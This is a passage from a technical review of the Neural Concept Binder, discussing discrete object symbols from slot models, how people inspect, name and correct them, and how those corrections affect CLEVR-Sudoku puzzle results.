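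*Neural Concept Binder* also doesn't say whether the trees received NLoTM's codes as indices or as codebook vectors, a choice that made a 52-point difference in the odd-one-out test. If they received indices, the codebook size would put NLoTM at a disadvantage when labels are scarce. With 64 equally common codes in a block, 20 objects would include only about 27 per cent of them. But this can't explain the 54.1 per cent with 2,000 labelled objects, because the tree would then have about 30 examples of each code.

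Wu and colleagues' own experiments were more favourable to NLoTM. On their CLEVR-Hard task, its codebook vectors scored 76 per cent on familiar combinations, compared with 80 per cent for SysBinder. Wu and colleagues used a large transformer, while Stammer and colleagues used decision trees, so their results don't contradict each other.

The choice of scenes may also favour clustering. Stammer and colleagues compared the methods only on CLEVR and CLEVR-Easy. CLEVR-Hard, with its many similar colours, would be a harder test for HDBSCAN.

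A more informative experiment would fit a codebook to the same frozen blocks that HDBSCAN clusters. *ProtoQuant* (2026) does this with ordinary image features, keeping the encoder fixed and training only the codebook vectors. Applying the same method to SysBinder's blocks would show whether NLoTM's difficulties come from codebooks in general or from training the codebook and the encoder together.

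For a small, readable vocabulary on scenes like these, clustering after training has worked better so far. It is also easier to repeat, because it takes a few hours without a GPU, while Wu and colleagues needed about 80 hours to train NLoTM's encoder and codebooks on a CLEVR dataset. Clustering also keeps the continuous blocks available for attributes such as position. NLoTM makes every block discrete, which Wu and colleagues name as a limitation.

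The drawback of clustering after training is that the encoder never adapts to the symbols. If the blocks for blue and purple overlap, HDBSCAN can merge them or leave many of them out, but it can't move them apart. Joint training could in principle separate them, because the codes affect the encoder's gradient. As a compromise, Stammer and colleagues suggest using the discovered symbols as labels to train the encoder further, but they don't test this.

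### Later discrete codes for objects

*Grouped Discrete Representation for Object-Centric Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of separate codes to the image patches that a slot model has to reconstruct. A standard dVAE gives each patch one of 4,096 tokens. The grouped version can instead give it a pair of codes from two lists of 64, which allows the same 4,096 combinations with only 128 entries. A black triangle and a black circle can then share their first code, whereas two single tokens would have nothing in common.

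These targets helped slot models find objects. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, they raised the foreground ARI of a model called SPOT from 37.5 to 39.7 per cent. Unused codes were a problem here too. On ClevrTex, removing a loss term that encourages the network to use all its codes lowered the sum of two ARI scores from 89.5 to 84.8.

In one example, changing the first code of an object's patches mainly altered its colour, and changing the second destroyed its texture. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training without labels can't guarantee such readable groups. The codes describe patches rather than whole objects and serve only as training targets, so a user who wants symbols for objects would still have to quantize or cluster the slots.

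Slot-MLLM (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a language model that can both interpret and generate images, produces discrete codes for slots. Like the Neural Concept Binder, it learns continuous slots first, then freezes the encoder and learns the codes. It uses residual quantization, which encodes a vector in several steps, each covering what the previous ones left over. To encode 7.3, for instance, it might choose the code for 7, then the code for 0.25 to cover most of the remaining 0.3, and so on. Each slot gets four codes from a shared list of 8,192, which allows about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations.

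Residual codes avoid an enormous codebook without dividing the slot into attributes. But the second code corrects the first, so there is no reason for it to mean "blue" or "cube". The method also trains its slots on 70 million image-text pairs, so it is not label-free in the way SysBinder is.

Chi and colleagues found that their model scored lower with discrete codes as input than with continuous slots. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the score fell from 57.3 to 54.5. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, it fell from 83.0 to 79.4. The final model therefore takes continuous slots as input and uses discrete codes only to generate images.

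Discrete codes can also preserve similarity directly. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) converts the numbers in pretrained slot features into bits with a thermometer code. Each bit is 1 if the number exceeds that bit's threshold. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the number 0.3 becomes 100, 0.6 becomes 110 and 0.9 becomes 111. Similar numbers differ in few bits, so a program can compare objects it has never encountered.

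SLOT-DWN uses small look-up tables to compare the bits of two objects. After training with only 5 objects, it classified pairs drawn from 95 other objects as the same or different with 98.6 per cent accuracy. OCRA, which applies a transformer to continuous slot features, reached 88.0 per cent, but was slightly better on two of the other three tasks. The two models use different reasoning methods, so the results don't isolate the effect of the code. A thermometer code is also much harder for a person to read than a symbol, because each of the 64 numbers in a slot becomes several bits, none of which has to correspond to a colour or a shape.

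## How can a person find out what a symbol stands for?

A symbol such as A3 has no name at first, so someone has to work out what its objects have in common. *Neural Concept Binder* describes four ways to do this. A person can look at examples of a symbol, compare examples of two symbols, insert a symbol's vector into another object and have the decoder draw the result, or measure which symbols lie close together. None requires retraining the network.

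### Looking at examples

The simplest way to inspect a symbol is to display the images that its stored exemplars came from. A user can also run more images through the encoder and collect the objects that receive the symbol.

Stammer and colleagues show such examples for the CLEVR-Easy model that has two symbols for purple, symbols 9 and 10 of its colour block (block 8). Symbol 8 of that block is ambiguous. In the shape block (block 2), symbol 4 is the one without an obvious shape.

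The examples don't show why a symbol is ambiguous. Symbol 4 might group objects by something other than shape, such as position, or it might contain objects whose shape the encoder represented badly. Someone could check the first explanation by sorting the examples by position and colour.

Examples can make the objects that share a symbol look more alike than they are. The hdbscan library takes its exemplars from the densest parts of a cluster, so they tend to resemble one another more than the other members do. A person who sees only exemplars may miss the objects at the edge of the cluster, where mistakes are most likely. A random sample of all the objects that receive the symbol is more representative.

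### Ruling out other descriptions

A few examples usually fit many descriptions. Suppose three examples of symbol 9 are all purple and in the left half of the image. The symbol could mean "purple", "on the left" or "purple and on the left". If it means "purple" and positions are random, all three examples will be on the left one time in eight. With ten examples, this would happen only about one time in a thousand.

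Testing a well-chosen object can identify the right description faster than looking at more examples. Another purple object on the left would receive symbol 9 under all three descriptions, so it would not help us choose between them. The two objects below give a different pair of results for each description.

| Test object | If 9 means "purple" | If 9 means "purple and on the left" | If 9 means "on the left" |
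|---|---|---|---|
| Purple, on the right | Symbol 9 | Another symbol | Another symbol |
| Red, on the left | Another symbol | Another symbol | Symbol 9 |

In block 8, the purple object on the right might receive symbol 10. That would be a counterexample to the name "purple" for symbol 9, and would suggest that position separates the two purple symbols. Repeating the test with several objects is useful because a single object may lie close to the boundary between two symbols.

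Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how the same problem affects scores for names. They imagine a unit in a network that responds only to pets, and test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat. The overlap in the table is the number of pictures that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

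| Name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A person can't tell from the activating pictures alone whether "pet" or "animal" is the better name, because both fit every picture. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't activate the symbol, so "animal" is too broad. Similarly, if half of all purple objects receive symbol 9 and the other half receive symbol 10, the name "purple" fits every example of symbol 9, but the overlap between the name and the symbol is only 0.5.

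Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by making a correct name too narrow or too broad and checking whether its score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Checking a name against only the strongest examples, probably the most common method, failed.

### Comparing two symbols

To find out why an object received H5 rather than H1, a person can display examples of both symbols side by side and look for a property that separates them.

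In the CLEVR model described at the start, people interpreted H5 as "red or gray" and H1 as "small". These names conflict, because a small gray object fits both but can receive only one symbol from block H. At least one of the names is therefore incomplete. For example, H5 might cover only large red and gray objects, which a person could check by looking up the symbols of some small gray objects. Comparing the names also shows that block H mixes colour with size.

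Comparing examples can also suggest differences that don't matter. Suppose a person compares three examples of symbol 9 with three of symbol 10, and considers ten irrelevant properties, each true of half of all objects. Each property has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the two sets perfectly, and the chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. With five examples of each symbol, that chance drops to about 2 per cent.

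A person may learn to tell two symbols apart without understanding both. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found this problem in a common type of experiment. Participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one network and 54 per cent for another, significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could sometimes answer by working out what the unit did not respond to. Similarly, someone who knows that H1 means "small" could sort many objects correctly between H1 and H5 without knowing what H5 means.

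### Changing a block and redrawing the object

To see how a different symbol would change an object, a user encodes the object's image, replaces one block with a vector stored for the other symbol, and has the decoder draw the result. Stammer and colleagues do this with block 2 of the CLEVR-Easy model. When they insert a vector from a different shape symbol, the object changes shape. As a control, they insert another vector from the same symbol, and the shape stays the same.

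Altering a block and having the decoder draw the result shows how the block affects the drawing, which looking at examples can't do. The block swaps used to test SysBinder work the same way. The user should compare the altered drawing with the decoder's drawing of the unaltered blocks, since the decoder may change some details of the original image even when no block is altered.

But the decoder draws the object from the continuous vector, not from the symbol. Suppose symbol 9 covers everything from light to dark purple, and the user inserts a vector from the dark end. The object turns dark purple, and the user may conclude that the symbol means dark purple, but a program that reads only the symbol can't distinguish the shades. The vector may also contain information that the clustering didn't capture. If inserting a shape vector also moves the object slightly to the left, the block contains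 some information about position, although its symbols may contain none.

Drawing with several vectors from the same symbol helps to show what the symbol stands for, because whatever changes from one vector to the next isn't part of its shared meaning. The stored prototype needs particular care, because it may not resemble the block of any real object.

When an attribute is spread over several blocks, changing only one of them can mislead the user. In the CLEVR model, people found gray in C4, H5, O13 and P6, and blue in C7, H4, O1 and P2. If a user replaces a gray object's C4 vector with one for C7, the other three blocks still come from a gray object, so the decoder might draw the object gray, blue or something in between. If it stays gray, the user could wrongly conclude that block C has nothing to do with colour. Changing all four blocks together and then restoring them one at a time would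 show how much each contributes.

For the same reason, a person can't always read an attribute from one symbol. If P2 means "blue, green or purple" and O1 means "small or blue", an object with both symbols is either blue or a small object that is green or purple. A third symbol, such as H4 for blue, could show which. The attribute a user cares about may therefore be encoded by a combination of symbols, and a user who inspects each symbol separately would miss it.

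### Measuring which symbols are close together

A user can also measure the distance between the vectors stored for two symbols of the same block. If the vectors for symbols 9 and 10 in block 8 are close together, that is evidence that the clustering split one colour in two.

Distances between symbols can also reveal problems in the encoder. If two symbols are close together but people see cubes under one and spheres under the other, the encoder has not separated the shapes well. Stammer and colleagues recommend this inspection for finding models whose continuous blocks are poor to begin with.

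A distance doesn't show in what respect two symbols are similar, however. Suppose a block has two numbers, the first mostly for colour and the second for position, with these prototypes:

| Symbol | Objects | Prototype | Distance from the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purple, on the left | (1, 0) | – |
| 2 | Blue, on the left | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | Purple, on the right | (1, 3) | 3 |

The first purple symbol is closest to the blue one, so merging symbols by distance alone would combine those two and leave the two purple symbols separate. A person who looked at the examples would see the mistake immediately.

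Distances between different blocks don't help either, because each block encodes objects in its own way. To find out whether C7 and H4 both mean blue, a user could count how often the same objects receive both symbols.

Distances between symbols may be most useful for deciding which pairs to inspect. Knab and colleagues point out that people can only inspect a concept vocabulary if it is small enough. A CLEVR block with 50 symbols has 1,225 pairs. A person can't compare them all, but could start with each symbol and its nearest neighbour, which gives at most 50 pairs.

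### How well people understand concepts from examples

*Neural Concept Binder* illustrates these four methods but reports no study with human participants. Even its experiments on human corrections used a decision tree, trained on the objects' true attributes, in place of a person. It is therefore unknown how often people would name the symbols correctly, how long they would need, or which kind of inspection would help them most. Studies of other vision models give some indication.

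*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 72 participants interpreted concepts that a classifier had learned without concept labels. They picked out an image that didn't belong with the others, chose an image to complete a set, and named what a set had in common. With the new model, LCBM, participants found the image that didn't belong up to 25 percentage points more often than with an earlier model, BotCL, and the completing image up to 64 points more often. They also agreed more closely on what to call a concept. How the model forms its concepts therefore makes a large difference to what people can recognise in the examples.

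Finding a suitable name for a symbol is easier than knowing exactly where it applies. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed participants images that strongly activated one of two features in a vision model. Most participants recognised the features as "branches" and "water". They then predicted how strongly each feature would respond to different parts of new images. On average, their predictions correlated with the true responses at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect, and participants disagreed considerably with one another. The study covered only two features and 16 participants, but it directly tested the difference between naming a feature and knowing where it applies.

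Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 377 participants and features from six vision models. For each feature, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heatmaps showing where it responded, and an image generated to activate it. Some then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to respond. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. Other participants described the features in their own words and rated their confidence.

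Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about the features of the pretrained model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.7 out of 5. Yet these features had the lowest score on the clicking task, and participants agreed least about what they meant. Participants also confidently gave some features inaccurate names. So a person who feels sure that symbol 9 means purple still has to test the name on other objects.

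The scores were higher for models whose features responded to small, well-defined areas of an image. When the areas were large and diffuse, participants had to guess what the parts had in common. The Neural Concept Binder's symbols might therefore be easier to understand, because each example shows one object on a plain background. But colour and material cover the whole object, so knowing where to look doesn't reveal which attribute the symbol stands for.

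Varied examples should help rule out irrelevant attributes. If the examples of a symbol include purple cubes, spheres and cylinders, shape can't be part of its meaning. But people may not draw this conclusion on their own. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) asked 33 participants to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The AI explained each judgment with a set of image snippets. In one condition, the people in the snippets were in the same position relative to the tracks as the person in the judged scene, but their actions varied, to suggest that the action didn't matter.

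Müller expected participants to rate this as highly as snippets that matched the scene exactly, but they rated it about as low as snippets that all showed the same wrong action. They were, however, very sensitive to a wrong position relative to the tracks. The experiment is only indirect evidence about inspection because it measured ratings of the AI, not the accuracy of names. Still, it suggests that a tool should point out which attributes vary among the examples rather than rely on users to notice.

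Comparing the names that different people choose can reveal other problems. In a study in *ConEx* (2026), participants see ten typical samples of each concept and describe it in one or two words. The researchers measure the similarity between descriptions of the same concept, which should ideally be high, and between descriptions of different concepts, which should ideally be low. In block 8, people would probably agree on "purple" for symbol 9 but also give that name to symbol 10, so the second measure could detect the duplicate.

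### Naming symbols automatically

Naming hundreds of symbols by hand would take a long time, so several researchers have tried to automate it. Stammer and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the examples of each symbol as a basis for corrections, but they didn't separately measure how often its descriptions were right.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared their participants with an automatic method. One model captioned small sections of the images, and Gemma, a language model, used the captions to name each feature and predict the feature's responses to other images. Gemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the true responses for "branches" and 0.88 for "water", both higher than the average participant's. When the researchers shuffled the captions as a control, the average correlation fell to about zero.

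The method performed much worse on a larger scale. Across 27 combinations of feature-finding method, vision model and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This may be partly because the features had no clear meaning, but the captions also leave out visual details, and many of the resulting names were generic. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the problem is the feature or the naming method.

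*CFM*, a vision model, names the concepts it finds in an image. In an experiment on everyday photographs, GPT-5-mini judged whether the ten highest-ranked concepts were present. *CFM* (2026) reports that these names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random. But the test only checks whether a name fits the image, so a name that is too broad can still pass. For example, "animal" would fit every picture that activates a pet unit.

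Checking a name on all images, including those that don't activate a unit, is expensive when people must supply the labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that fully checking one name with three raters per image would cost about $600. They cut the cost of their whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720, mainly by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings in a way that accounts for rating errors.

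Rater errors matter most for rare concepts. The raters gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them, but also wrongly mark about 129 of the others. Unless the researcher corrects for these errors, a good name would look wrong. CLEVR records each object's attributes, so a researcher can avoid this problem and check a name against thousands of objects at almost no cost.

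In the same study, a method called Linear Explanations gave the most accurate descriptions of units in two vision models. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and it did better than recent methods in which a language model writes the description. A similar format might suit symbols such as H5, because a single word would leave out either red or gray.

De Santis and colleagues expect that models combining vision and language could take over naming concepts, but warn that these models may work less well in fields their training data barely covers. People are especially likely to need label-free discovery in those fields, because no one has yet supplied a vocabulary.

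## How are wrong symbols corrected, and how much does it help?

A person can correct a faulty symbol by editing the retrieval corpus, which pairs stored vectors with symbols, or by retraining the encoder, which produces the vectors. *Neural Concept Binder* tests only edits to the corpus, because retraining an encoder with feedback works much as it does in earlier systems.

### Editing the stored table

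Each row of the table holds one vector and its symbol, and a user can change the rows in three ways:

- **Merge:** overwrite one symbol with another wherever it occurs. To merge the two purple symbols in block 8 of the CLEVR-Easy model, the user changes every 10 to a 9. The vectors stay as they are.
- **Delete:** remove rows. This can mean a single misplaced exemplar or every vector of a bad symbol.
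- **Add:** insert new rows. A new vector can extend an existing symbol, or several vectors can define a new one.

The earlier example with one-number blocks shows how the edits differ. Symbol A has vectors at 0 and 0.6, B has one at 2, and C has one at 5.

| Edit | Block at 1.1 | Block at 2.0 | Block at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B |
| Merge B into A | A | A | A |
| Delete B | A | A | C |
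| Delete A's exemplar at 0.6 | B | B | B |
| Add an exemplar for B at 1.2 | B | B | B |
| Add a new symbol D at 3.2 | A | B | D |

Deleting B moves each of its blocks to the nearest remaining symbol. The block at 2.0 goes to A, at a distance of 1.4, and the block at 3.0 goes to C. If A and B both stood for purple and C for blue, deleting B would label some purple objects blue, whereas merging B into A would keep all the purple objects under one symbol. Merging is therefore safer for duplicate symbols, and deletion suits symbols whose examples have nothing in common.

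These edits take effect immediately, and a user who keeps a copy of the table can undo them. But any program that relies on a removed symbol must change too. For example, after the merge in block 8, a program that looked for symbol 10 would find no objects.

### Three rules for deletion

Removing rows can destroy useful information when few symbols remain. Suppose a user wants to keep A but considers both B and C useless. If only A's vectors were left, every block would become A, and the symbol would no longer distinguish anything. Stammer and colleagues therefore use three rules, depending on how many symbols the user wants to keep in a block:

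1. **None:** all the vectors get the same symbol. The block then carries no information, but it stays in place so that every object's code keeps the same length.
2. **One:** the unwanted symbols become a single symbol. In the example, B and C would merge, and the block would still separate A from everything else.
3. **Two or more:** the unwanted symbols' rows disappear from the table, and the lookup assigns their objects to the nearest remaining symbols.

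Only the third rule removes vectors. The first rule is useful for a block that records nothing relevant to the task, such as a position block when only colour and shape matter.

### When the encoder needs retraining

Editing the table cannot separate objects that have the same vector. If the encoder gives a cube and a sphere the same shape block of 2.0, they will share a symbol however the user arranges the rows, so the encoder has to change.

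A user could label the attributes of some objects and train the encoder to predict them, or use interactive learning, in which a person marks features that the model should not have relied on. Both take more work than editing a table. After retraining, the user also has to rebuild the table and inspect the symbols again, and may lose earlier corrections.

### How CLEVR-Sudoku works

Stammer and colleagues created a puzzle called CLEVR-Sudoku to measure the effect of corrections. An ordinary Sudoku is a 9 by 9 grid in which every row, column and 3 by 3 box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. In the main version of CLEVR-Sudoku, 30 cells are blank and the other 51 each contain a picture of one object instead of a digit.

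Each digit stands for a combination of attributes. In one puzzle, every 1 is a yellow sphere, though the spheres differ in other ways, such as position. The puzzles based on CLEVR-Easy use shape and colour, while those based on CLEVR also use size and material. The combinations change from puzzle to puzzle, so the system has to learn them each time from 1, 3, 5 or 10 example pictures per digit. It solves a puzzle in three steps:

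1. The Neural Concept Binder turns every picture into symbols.
2. A decision tree learns from the example pictures which symbols go with which digit, then reads the 51 pictures in the grid.
3. A conventional Sudoku program fills the blanks. It rules out digits that would break the rules, tries one of the remaining possibilities, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

There are 1,000 puzzles for each dataset. To reduce the influence of chance, Stammer and colleagues trained ten trees with different random seeds on every puzzle and averaged the results.

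Duplicate symbols make the number of examples important. For example, a digit might stand for purple cubes, with purple objects equally likely to receive symbol 9 or symbol 10. A single example can then show only one of these symbols, while three examples include both 75 per cent of the time and ten include both 99.8 per cent of the time. Merging the two symbols would remove the problem even with one example.

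The tree is also more likely to rely on irrelevant symbols, such as those for position, when it has only nine objects to learn from. Emptying the position block would stop it from relying on position.

### What one misread cell costs

The Sudoku program accepts the digits from the tree as facts, so one misread picture usually makes the puzzle impossible to solve. If the tree reads each cell correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 51 correctly is

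0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60.

About 40 per cent of the puzzles would therefore fail, although only one cell in a hundred is wrong.

In practice, the errors cluster in some puzzles, so they are not independent. With three examples per digit on CLEVR-Easy, the tree misread 5.25 per cent of the cells when it used the supervised baseline, which has a slot attention network trained on attribute labels. If those errors were independent, only about 6 per cent of the puzzles would be readable (0.9475⁵¹), but the system solved 40 per cent.

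An error rate of 5.25 per cent across 51 cells means an average of 2.7 misread cells per puzzle. If the 40 per cent of puzzles the system solved contain none, the others contain about 4.5 each. Each digit fills between five and six of the 51 cells on average, so a tree that learned one digit wrongly could easily cause this many errors. One wrong attribute in an example picture might be enough to mislead the tree.

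Results on puzzles with other numbers of blanks support this explanation. The table shows results on CLEVR-Easy for the supervised baseline with five examples per digit, which misread 4.89 per cent of the cells.

| Pictures in the grid | Solved if errors were independent | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 3% | 39% |
| 51 | 8% | 42% |
| 31 | 21% | 48% |

Removing more than half of the pictures raised the solved share by only 9 points. Whether the tree had learned the digits correctly apparently mattered more than how many pictures it had to read.

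The all-or-nothing scoring is partly due to the choice of Sudoku program. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) describes the same weakness in a system that reads handwritten digits and passes them to a solver that cannot revise them. Other solvers can use the rules of Sudoku to correct misread digits. If a row seems to contain two 7s and one of them could also be a 1, the solver can change that 7 to a 1.

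*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) reports a system that solved 93.3 per cent of puzzles with handwritten digits, after its solver had corrected misread digits in 20 per cent of the grids. *Casper* (2026) adds a step that adjusts the digit probabilities so that no digit repeats within a row, column or box. This step corrected almost 95 per cent of the reading errors. A solver of this kind might have solved many more puzzles using the Neural Concept Binder's unrevised symbols.

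### Results before and after revision

Stammer and colleagues revised the symbols in two ways. In one, GPT-4 described examples of each symbol, and fixed rules turned its descriptions into deletions and merges. In the other, a program simulated a human who deleted unhelpful symbols. They also reported results for the simulated human's edits after excluding models with poor continuous blocks. A person could recognise such blocks from the distances between symbols.

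The tables give the percentage of puzzles solved, with the standard deviation over the training runs. There were three runs before any exclusion.

| CLEVR-Easy | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 6.1 ± 4.4 | 47.3 ± 33.1 | 55.0 ± 31.9 | 63.2 ± 27.5 |
| GPT-4's edits | 34.6 ± 43.5 | 48.3 ± 34.8 | 54.3 ± 30.9 | 61.8 ± 26.1 |
| Simulated human's edits | 54.4 ± 37.4 | 64.0 ± 28.5 | 67.1 ± 24.8 | 70.1 ± 21.5 |
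| Same, poor models excluded | 50.8 ± 45.4 | 62.0 ± 34.8 | 66.4 ± 30.4 | 70.4 ± 26.4 |
| Supervised baseline | 35.2 ± 5.6 | 40.1 ± 3.8 | 42.1 ± 3.1 | 44.4 ± 2.5 |

| CLEVR | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 12.4 ± 8.5 | 26.6 ± 18.5 | 38.2 ± 27.0 |
| GPT-4's edits | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 16.2 ± 11.9 | 21.8 ± 15.8 | 27.8 ± 20.1 |
| Simulated human's edits | 3.2 ± 4.6 | 36.2 ± 32.6 | 44.8 ± 35.6 | 49.0 ± 37.1 |
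| Same, poor models excluded | 4.8 ± 4.8 | 54.0 ± 25.4 | 66.7 ± 21.5 | 72.7 ± 19.5 |
| Supervised baseline | 54.9 ± 6.0 | 70.0 ± 2.8 | 73.9 ± 1.7 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |

When the tree received the true attributes instead of symbols, the system solved every puzzle, even with one example per digit. All the failures in the tables therefore come from errors in recognising the objects.

The simulated human's edits helped most on CLEVR-Easy with one example, where the average rose from 6 to 54 per cent. With ten examples, it rose only from 63 to 70 per cent. The tree can probably learn which symbols are irrelevant when it has enough examples, which leaves less for a human to correct. The edits hardly helped on CLEVR with one example, possibly because the simulated human could not merge duplicate symbols.

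On CLEVR-Easy, even the unrevised symbols beat the supervised baseline with three or more examples. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the baseline suffers more from a single wrong attribute, while the Neural Concept Binder often spreads the same information over several symbols. The baseline also did worse on CLEVR-Easy than on CLEVR. They attribute this to CLEVR-Easy having fewer attributes, which forces more digits to share a colour or shape, so an error about one attribute affects more digits.

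The symbols from SysBinder's own memory solved no puzzles. The tree misread between 87 and 89 per cent of the cells, about as many as random guessing among nine digits would. This is surprising, because trees trained on 50 labelled CLEVR-Easy objects identified 78 per cent of the attributes from the same kind of code. The Sudoku result may therefore understate how useful those codes are.

### How much the results vary between models

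The spreads are so large that the averages describe few of the individual models. The version that excludes poor models makes it possible to reconstruct some of the separate results. On CLEVR with ten examples, three models averaged 48.97 per cent after the simulated human's edits. If the researchers excluded one of them, the remaining two averaged 72.68 per cent, so the excluded model must have solved

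3 × 48.97 − 2 × 72.68 = 1.55 per cent.

Given their standard deviation, the other two are 53 and 92 per cent. Together, the three values give the published standard deviation of 37.1, which confirms that one model was missing from the second average.

| After the simulated human's edits | Excluded model | Other two models |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, 10 examples | 2% | 53% and 92% |
| CLEVR-Easy, 1 example | 62% | 5% and 96% |
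| CLEVR-Easy, 10 examples | 69% | 44% and 97% |

Inspecting the distances between symbols does not reliably predict which models will do well. On CLEVR, it correctly identified a model that could hardly solve anything, but on CLEVR-Easy, it excluded the middle-performing model and kept the worst one.

The rise from 38 to 73 per cent on CLEVR also reflects both the edits and the exclusion of the failed model, which is counted only in the unrevised average. Before revision, the other two models averaged at most 57 per cent, even if the failed model solved no puzzles, so the edits added at least 15 points for these two.

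GPT-4's revisions raised the average share of CLEVR-Easy puzzles solved with one example from 6 to 35 per cent, but almost all of the gain came from one of the three models. An average of 34.6 with a standard deviation of 43.5 is possible only if one model solved about 96 per cent of the puzzles and the other two solved less than 8 per cent each. Before revision, none of them could have solved more than about 12 per cent. A few good edits can therefore greatly improve one model and barely help another, but three models are too few to show how often each happens.

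### What the simulated human knew

Stammer and colleagues simulated the human without inspecting any images. They trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true attributes from their symbols, measured how much each symbol contributed to the predictions, and deleted the symbols that contributed little.

This procedure uses labels that the Neural Concept Binder never receives. A symbol for position doesn't help predict colour, shape, size or material, so the tree identifies it as unimportant. Those four attributes also define the digits in CLEVR-Sudoku. Deleting the position symbols therefore gives the system advance information about which differences between objects matter for the puzzle. Part of the improvement comes from this supervision rather than from easier editing.

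A real person would know some of this too. For example, someone who saw objects of every colour and shape under one symbol could conclude that the symbol was irrelevant to the puzzle. But a person would judge from a limited number of examples, while the tree learns from labelled objects and applies the same standard to every symbol. A fairer comparison would give other methods the same labels, for instance to choose the useful blocks or to retrain the encoder.

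The simulated human could only delete symbols, although merging would be the obvious way to correct two symbols that both mean purple. Deletion sometimes has the same effect as merging. If the tree relies on symbol 9 and treats symbol 10 as unimportant, deleting 10 reassigns each of its objects to the nearest remaining symbol, which may well be 9. But some objects can end up with a symbol that means blue, as in the example with A, B and C.

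### How accurately real people correct concepts

Experiments with concept bottleneck models give some idea of how well real people might correct symbols. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 participants, some of whom could correct the concepts a model had detected. In one task, participants had to distinguish two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. Those who could make corrections changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. About a third of them never changed any.

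At these rates, someone who reviewed 200 symbols, 40 of them faulty, would correct about 13 and spoil 8 good ones. The comparison is rough, because the participants worked on individual images and had no training as editors. But mistakes in a retrieval corpus could do more damage, because one edit affects every image the system processes afterwards.

Participants classified 88 per cent of the birds correctly when they changed at least one concept, and 79 per cent when they changed none. Changing concepts brought no such gain in a second task, where participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. The concepts in that task were also more subjective, such as whether an email created time pressure. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help most when the concepts are easy to identify and the task is unfamiliar. Colours and shapes should be easy to identify, but a symbol such as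 H5, which covers red and gray objects, may not be.

Correcting a model's concepts doesn't always lead to better answers. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with dermatology expertise to diagnose skin conditions, and 104 others to play blackjack, with a model's help. Participants' changes often made the concepts more accurate but did not significantly improve the diagnoses or the choice of moves. The experts who changed concepts were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who did not.

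Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently than the participants did. CLEVR-Sudoku partly avoids this problem because a new decision tree learns from the revised symbols in every puzzle. A classifier trained on the old symbols might benefit less.

### Why GPT-4 removed too much

GPT-4's edits lowered the solved share on CLEVR with ten examples from 38 to 28 per cent, and the share of misread cells rose from 4.5 to 7.2 per cent. Both differences are small compared with the variation between models, but Stammer and colleagues found that GPT-4's descriptions led to far more deletions on CLEVR than the simulated human made. These deletions probably removed useful symbols, which is a likely cause of the worse results.

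The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 looked at a set of images and listed the attributes and values that it found, such as "color: red, blue".
2. For each symbol, it saw up to 25 examples and chose values from this list to describe every object.
3. If the objects under one symbol had no value in common, the procedure deleted the symbol. If all the objects under two symbols of the same block had a value in common, it merged them.

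A single error by GPT-4 can cause the procedure to delete a correct symbol. Suppose a symbol has 25 examples, all of them purple, and GPT-4 names each object's colour correctly 98 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that it describes all 25 as purple is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the procedure would delete the symbol unless the objects also shared some other value.

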